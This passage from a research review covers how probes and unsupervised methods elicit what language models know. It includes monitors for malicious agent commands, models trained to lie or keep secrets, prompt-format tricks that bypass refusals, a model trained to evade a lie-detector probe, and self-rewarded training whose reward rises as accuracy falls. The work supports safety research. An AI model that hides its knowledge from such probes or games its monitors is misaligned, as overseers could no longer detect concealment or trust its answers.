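The normalization in CCS and PCA relies on balanced answers, so both methods should fail when the training data is completely one-sided. If every solution in the training set is wrong, normalization should remove the difference between true and false altogether.

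On GSM8K, however, CCS and PCA did at least as well when every training solution was incorrect as when half were correct, but significantly worse when every solution was correct. The argument predicts the same harm whether the solutions are all correct or all incorrect, so it must be incomplete. Perhaps wrong solutions vary in how obviously wrong they are. Normalization removes only their average, so some variation along the truth direction would remain for the probe to find.

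The results were worse on a more realistic task, detecting malicious computer commands. Canavan and colleagues took 3,438 sequences of ten commands from Ctrl-Z, an earlier study of ways to control AI agents. In every sequence, the agent tried to complete an assigned task, and in the malicious ones it also downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. The training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe.

Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence as safer than a randomly chosen malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With training sets that were 99% or 100% safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on the larger model scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87. It never used the commands for training, so their imbalance couldn't affect it. On the smaller model, the same kind of probe scored only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 with balanced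 training data.

Even 0.87 is a modest score when attacks are rare. If ten of 10,000 sequences were malicious, about 1,300 safe sequences would, on average, rank as more suspicious than a given malicious one. At 0.75, about 2,500 would.

Scores were already low with balanced data, so imbalance was not the only problem. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a post about the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute the low scores to salient features such as the length of the text. A method could have scored better than chance by recognizing the style of a weaker model, which had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones.

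A developer might try to fix the imbalance by asking the model for rough labels and resampling the data to balance them. Canavan and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. They note that the rough labels could follow a salient feature other than truth.

### When some questions have no answer

The third test mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and opinions something in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

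relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

Var(X) = ½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²

where G is the set of scores on math, P is the set of scores on politics, μ_G and μ_P are their averages, and X is an equal mixture of the two. The table shows made-up examples, with half of the scores at each value.

| Behavior | Math scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure about politics | +4, −4 | +1, −1 | 94% |
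| Equally sure about both | +4, −4 | +4, −4 | 50% |
| Separates the two subjects | +4, −4 | all +8 | 33% |

Some methods ranked the math solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. But every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%, so they were about as confident about political opinions as about arithmetic. CCS mostly learned to tell math from politics. Bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

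A supervised probe did much better when its training target for opinions was 0.5, so the activations contain the information needed to treat opinions differently. Nothing in the unsupervised methods rewards using this information. The confidence term in the CCS loss penalizes a probability of 0.5, and bootstrapping can only assign the labels True and False.

Canavan and colleagues admit that the mixture is artificial. The large difference between math and politics probably made it easier for methods to sort examples by subject, but that does not explain the result for bootstrapping, which sorted the political answers by their leaning.

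### How far easy questions can help

Training on easy questions addresses salience directly, because the labels indicate which feature to look for. But a feature that predicts the right answer on easy questions may not predict it on hard ones.

Earlier evidence on this was mixed. Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on easy data often did about as well on hard problems as models trained on hard data, while other researchers found hard data more useful. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, suspected that part of the disagreement came from using human judgments of difficulty. They used the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks to fit

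P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. They then sorted each benchmark into ten levels, fine-tuned models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighboring levels. As the gap grew, the benefit shrank, and sometimes the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

They also found that human measures such as school grade were weak predictors of which questions were hard for models. This complicates the plan for elicitation, because people would choose easy questions by what they can label, and those questions may not be easy for the model.

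*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports a better result on planning problems. Every training method except ordinary supervised fine-tuning improved performance on problems harder than those in the training set.

How well truth probes work seems to depend on the type of task as well as its difficulty. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". Probes in the early layers of an 8-billion-weight Llama model mislabeled almost every negated statement, but probes in the middle layers handled negation well. The probes generalized poorly when checking a statement took several steps, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany. The counting tasks used the same kind of facts about cities, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the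 failure.

### Combining the approaches

Canavan and colleagues hoped that unsupervised methods and labelled easy questions could make up for each other's weaknesses. Unsupervised training on the hard data would find features that matter there, and the labels on the easy questions would rule out features that don't track truth. The simplest version trains one probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard data and a supervised loss on the easy data.

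Ensembling is the second proposal. If the most salient feature is not truth, one of the next few might be, so they combined up to 256 random probes or PCA components into one score. They set the weights in two ways:

- Consensus weighting adds the probes one at a time. It gives each a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise.
- Easy-to-hard weighting gives more weight to probes that do well on the easy questions. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on those questions gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

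Consensus has a weakness: if most probes partly follow political leaning, the ensemble will too. Easy-to-hard weighting resembles Burns's suggestion to list a model's truth-like features and work out which one is truth.

Neither proposal worked reliably. The clearest gain was the PCA ensembles' success on LIAR, but it did not carry over to Civil Comments. On math mixed with politics, a PCA ensemble weighted by easy questions ranked even the math solutions poorly. On the mostly safe commands, none of the combined methods matched the plain easy-to-hard probe on the larger model, so using the unbalanced data seems to have hurt more than it helped.

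### Failures that nobody sees

Canavan and colleagues could detect these failures only because they had correct labels for the test questions. A developer who uses unsupervised elicitation because no such labels exist would not notice them. Answers that follow political leaning can be as confident and consistent as true ones, so the CCS loss would be low either way. Good scores on GSM8K would not rule out these failures, since the same methods do well there and badly on LIAR. If the developer were looking for AI systems that break the law in ways people can't detect, they might not discover the failure until it led to a catastrophe.

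One common method of reinforcement learning without labels has a model answer a problem several times and rewards the answers that agree with the majority. If seven of ten attempts make the same mistake, training rewards that mistake, and next time eight attempts may make it. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), every method that took its reward from the model itself raised accuracy at first and then lowered it. The reward kept rising as accuracy fell, so a developer who could see only the reward would have thought training was going well.

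*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traces the collapse to wrong majority answers. Their share grew steadily before performance dropped, and leaving them out of training kept the model stable. But this requires knowing which answers are wrong, so the paper proposes getting correct labels for some of the problems.

### What later work adds

Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the model, including ICM's full procedure, or weak-to-strong methods, which train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Fine-tuning may or may not work better on the three challenges. They also did not study AI systems that deliberately interfere with elicitation, or consistency checks more elaborate than those in CCS and bootstrapping.

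There has been progress on one kind of distracting feature, the wording of the instruction. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, trained a probe on activations from the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" Its AUROC was 0.815, but it fell to 0.650 when the question asked whether the answer was incorrect. To repair the probe, they recorded activations for the same answer under different instructions and took the differences. A few directions, typically eight, accounted for most of the consistent change. With those directions as the columns of a matrix E, the repaired probe is

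w′ = (I − EEᵀ) w

It scored 0.802 on the negated question, which was not used to find the directions. Removing random directions did not help. Training the original probe w requires correct labels, although finding E does not. The method also requires varying the distraction while keeping everything else the same, which is easy when the distraction is an instruction but much harder when it is a misconception nobody has noticed.

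Fine-tuning has done well in a related setting. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, a team of AI agents based on Claude searched for ways to train a 4-billion-weight model using labels from a much weaker one. A score of 0 meant no improvement over the weak model, and 1 meant matching a model trained on correct labels. Two researchers tuned a set of methods by hand, including unsupervised elicitation, and the best of these scored 0.23 at judging chatbot replies. The agents' best method scored 0.97 on the same task.

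Another of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, combines an unsupervised probe with imperfect labels. It uses the weak model's labels to set the sign of a CCS probe, then fine-tunes the strong model mainly on examples where the probe and the weak model agree. A final stage adjusts the model so that its answers are confident and reverse when the two replies are swapped. A model that preferred longer replies would also satisfy both conditions, so this stage doesn't protect against learning a salient feature other than truth.

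The experiments did not include the three challenges. The researchers had removed shortcuts from the data where they could, and had balanced the true and false labels on coding questions. When they tried another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it gained half a point, within the noise. The agents also submitted their predictions as often as they liked to a program that scored them against the correct labels, so a developer without such labels could not have run the same search.

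## Eliciting knowledge from models that answer falsely or withhold it

When elicitation fails on an ordinary model, either the method is too weak or the model doesn't know the answer. Researchers can rule out the second explanation by testing the method on a model they know has the answer but doesn't give it. Some train a model to make errors or keep a secret, and others use a model whose developer has trained it to avoid certain subjects.

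### Models that make errors for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion weights, on each of 12 sets of yes-no questions. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a plausible but unreliable rule if it contained "Bob". One of Bob's rules adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so 23 plus 14 is 47 instead of 37. Another places a city in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

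The truth was still in the model's activations when it answered for Bob, and probes trained on correct labels could read it from the final layer almost as well in Bob's prompts (an AUROC of 0.862) as in Alice's (0.867). But a developer who needs elicitation would not have those labels. In the main test, Mallen and colleagues therefore trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The probes had to generalize both from easy questions to hard ones and from Alice's prompts to Bob's, which the model often answers falsely.

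They scored each probe by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, which is the ceiling. The floor is 0.53, the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The best probe scored 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling. The table shows averages over models and datasets, at a layer chosen using only the training questions.

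| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best supervised probe | 75% | – |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | 54% | 15% |
| PCA | 54% | 36% |

Adding hard questions to the training data made CCS much worse here, even though it finds its direction without correct answers and so should be able to learn from questions that nobody can label. CCS did best when restricted to easy questions, but a developer can label those and use the supervised probe, which does better. Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and PCA do not benefit directly from being unsupervised. Even the 15% depended on Alice's correct labels to decide which side of the probe meant "true". One likely reason for the drop is that Bob's rule, like any yes-no rule, can satisfy the CCS loss.

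The advantage of CCS was that it rarely learned to predict what the model would say instead of what was true. Its score on Alice's easy questions predicted its score on Bob's hard ones, so a developer could tell which probes to trust. Supervised probes were less predictable, especially in later layers, where they sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using the earliest layer that came close to the best score on the training questions.

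CCS depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When the wording of the questions for Mistral 7B varied, the share of the gap that CCS recovered fell from 67% to −1%, while the best supervised probe's share fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every prompt with the same question about factual correctness brought CCS back to 52%.

Mallen and colleagues also used the same probes to detect untrustworthy answers without examples of Bob's behavior. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions and flagged prompts whose outputs were far from that pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95 for the best probes. The detector might have partly relied on the name "Bob", but it did worse on the datasets where the model had barely learned Bob's errors, so it was probably detecting more than the name.

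### Models that keep a secret

The quirky models give wrong answers, but they don't deny knowing anything. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while refusing to reveal it:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- One follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, but won't decode it for the user.
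- One answers as though the user were female (or, in another version, male), but denies knowing the user's gender.

The secret word and the gender never appear explicitly in the training data, so the model has to infer them. Cywiński and colleagues used tasks that require the secret, such as questions whose right answer depends on the user's gender, to confirm that the model had inferred it.

To score a technique, the researchers gave its output to a smaller language model, the auditor, which tried to guess the secret. The auditor had one guess if the secret was the word or the gender, and five if it was the instruction. The baseline was the auditor's success rate when it saw only a prompt and the reply from the model keeping the secret. Some prompts asked for the secret directly, and others were ordinary requests whose replies might reveal it.

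On direct questions, the most effective techniques changed the format of the conversation to bypass the model's refusals, and they raised the auditor's success rate above 90% for the instruction and the gender. Almost no technique worked well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that token.

Techniques that read the activations helped less but still beat the baseline in most settings. One, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to activations from a middle layer to show which tokens they make most likely. Another lists the active features of a sparse autoencoder. Cywiński and colleagues also extracted the same kind of information from the original model, which had no secret, and it generally didn't help the auditor. The exception was the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

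These techniques did worse on direct questions because a model can refuse without retrieving the secret, in which case its activations may not contain it. A model's training can also make a secret unrealistically easy to find. In an earlier version of the experiment, the fine-tuning data for the word and gender models contained no unrelated conversations, and the activations were biased towards the secret on all kinds of text. Reading the activations was much better at finding the secret word in that version than after the team added ordinary chat data.

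*Activation Oracles* (2025) uses the same three secrets to test a language model trained to answer questions about a second model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to detect particular concepts, so when an oracle finds nothing, the activations may still contain the information.

### Censored models

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies concealment that researchers had not built in, using Chinese models trained to avoid politically sensitive subjects. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often make false statements about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge.

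Casademunt and colleagues wrote 90 test questions on 12 such subjects and matched them with more than 1,500 facts. They took the facts from an uncensored OpenAI model's answers and used a Google model to check them. A grader counted how many of the facts each reply stated or contradicted. In one version of the test, the team pooled ten replies to each question and counted a fact as revealed if the replies stated it more often than they contradicted it.

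Three kinds of technique worked best: having the model continue plain text instead of replying as an assistant, putting examples of truthful answers in the prompt, and fine-tuning the model on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects. This fine-tuning raised the share of facts revealed in ten replies from 26% to 73% on the smaller of two Qwen3 models, which has 8 billion weights. The first two techniques also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. No technique eliminated false replies.

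The training examples didn't mention the censored subjects, so the facts must have come from the model. Deeb and Roger's retraining test relies on the same reasoning. To check that the model wasn't picking up a Western model's knowledge, Casademunt and colleagues also had the censored models write the training data themselves, which generally worked better. The model may never have learned some of the facts on the list, so the 73% doesn't measure the share of its own knowledge that it revealed.

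Examples of ordinary chat in the prompt provided much of the benefit of truthful examples, and fine-tuning on ordinary instructions also made the replies more truthful. Some of the techniques may therefore work by disrupting the models' learned censorship. One technique that had worked well on the secret-keeping models made the censored models less honest, so techniques that work on artificial secrets may not work elsewhere.

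The censored models were also good at recognizing their own falsehoods. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a model its own reply as if another model had written it, the model judged the reply's accuracy almost as well as an uncensored model did. Asking a model to confess was less reliable, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful replies than after false ones. Probes trained on unrelated true statements nearly matched the smaller model's own judgments but did worse on the larger model.

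### Knowledge that the answer fails to use

A model can also give wrong answers without being trained to conceal the right ones. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the answers of six base models and the assistants made from them. One task was to judge negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China."

Laubrock measured both with d′, which can be calculated from AUROC:

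d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

where z converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives 0, an AUROC of 0.8 gives about 1.2, and a negative value means that the model tends to rank false statements as truer than true ones. With 748 pairs of statements, the highest measurable value is 4.54.

| Model | Probe on base model | Base model's answers | Assistant's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
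| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The probe was perfect on all six base models, but four of the models gave answers that were much less accurate than the probe. Assistant training largely or completely fixed the answers of those four. The two Gemma results are less certain because the Gemma base models rarely answered "True" or "False".

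The base models seem to have ignored the word "not". A probe trained on OLMo 2's or Apertus's activations for simple statements ranked false negated statements above true ones, as it would if it tracked only whether the city and country belonged together. Laubrock also traced part of the improvement from fine-tuning to the activations at the positions after the statement. When Laubrock copied these from the fine-tuned model into OLMo 2's base model at layer 16 of 32, the base model's d′ rose from 0.63 to 3.26, about the same as the fine-tuned model's 3.20. The base model's later layers could therefore use the information when it was in the right form.

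Assistant training had the opposite effect on a second task, telling whether a person or an AI had written a German text. It lowered d′ by an average of 0.34 across three kinds of text. Probes reached a median d′ of 2.66 on newspaper articles, but the assistants' answers ranged from −1.01 to 0.07.

This second result is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge. Simple word counts separated the newspaper articles almost perfectly, so the probe may have relied on clues that were present in the model's activations but that the model didn't use to identify authorship. The negated statements don't have this problem, because their wording alone doesn't show which country Bokaro is in.

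Laubrock also showed that labels can improve or worsen how a model uses its information. Adding about 2,000 correctly labeled news articles to OLMo 2's fine-tuning data raised d′ on other newspaper articles from −0.06 to 2.18. It lowered d′ on short chat messages from 0.04 to −0.58, because the signs of AI writing differed between news and chats. A developer who tested only on news would have missed this decline.

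### Looking for suppressed knowledge after unlearning

All these models still had knowledge that was missing from their answers, so the same methods might reveal knowledge that unlearning has only suppressed. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied supervised probes and the contrast-pair approach behind CCS to the model that had supposedly forgotten Harry Potter. On easy questions with two options, the probes identified the right answer as accurately as they did in the original model. This was a lenient test, though, because the unlearned model could also answer Harry Potter trivia about as well as the original when asked directly.

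Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, compared concealment with unlearning more directly. The method borrows from a police technique that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among false ones and looks for a stronger reaction. It gives the model a question with several options and records the activation x at the end of each. From questions the model answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal anything, it calculates the direction

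w = average of (x for the correct option − mean x for the wrong options)

On a new question, the method picks the option whose activation has the largest product with w. The table shows how often that option was correct, and the same figure for questions the model had never been able to answer. A password-locked model shows its full ability only when the prompt contains a password.

| Model | Treatment | Correct option found | Questions it never knew |
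|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Password lock | 93% | about 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Circuit breaking | 90% | about 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | RMU | 39% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMU | 36% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO | 38% | 35% |

The method easily found concealed answers but found almost nothing after unlearning. On a third model, Zephyr-7B, its score fell only partway, to 46% after RMU and 51% after NPO. When the score drops to its level on questions whose answers the model doesn't know, Dingeto treats this as evidence that the knowledge is gone, but accepts that further fine-tuning might restore some of it. Relearning has restored knowledge after both RMU and NPO, so the result is better read as the method failing to detect suppressed knowledge. Dingeto also trained a model to hide its knowledge from the method, and the score fell to the same level while the model kept its abilities.

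The difference may come from what each model still computes. A model that gives hints about a secret word has to represent the word to produce good hints. An unlearned model doesn't have to represent the removed knowledge to produce its answers, and RMU disrupts the activations that a probe would read.

Decoders and probes trained on the unlearned model itself have found more. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a small decoder for each layer on the model's activations, using part of the forget set, and tested the decoders on the rest. They could still recover unwanted content after various unlearning methods on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. This approach requires the correct answers for part of the forget set, and a decoder might learn patterns in the benchmark as well as information from the model. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a probe to recognize memorized passages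 and tested it on a passage left out of its training. The probe still worked after five unlearning methods and after weight editing, but it detects only that the model has memorized a passage, not what the passage contains.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, tried to do without answers altogether. They take a question about a subject, replace the identifying name, and subtract the second version's activations from the first's. If a model knows the subject, these differences should point in similar directions across questions. One of their measures averages the differences within ten batches of questions and calculates

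scatter = 2 − 2c

where c is the average cosine similarity between the batches' directions. Scatter is 0 if they all point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles.

In ten models, scatter was lower for Harry Potter than for TOFU's invented authors. The choice of questions could explain part of this difference, since 100 TOFU questions at 20 per author must involve at least five unrelated people, while the Harry Potter questions share one fictional world. After unlearning, the measures correlated only moderately with recovery, and in conflicting directions. More scatter went with less recovery when the prompt supplied related context (−0.51), but higher values of a related measure of spread went with more recovery when Peleg and colleagues altered the activations (0.48). A tester therefore can't tell from these measures alone whether a model's knowledge is recoverable.

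Of the methods that worked on the censored models, fine-tuning on unrelated material applies most directly to unlearned ones. It doesn't require the model, before fine-tuning, to represent the relevant fact when given a question, and Hu and colleagues had already used much the same approach, with harmless text, to bring back forgotten facts. Having a model judge proposed answers also avoids relying on the answers it generates, and unlearned models have often recognized answers they could no longer produce. But someone has to include the right answer among those proposed, which is easy when testing for a known fact and much harder when nobody knows what the model might still contain.
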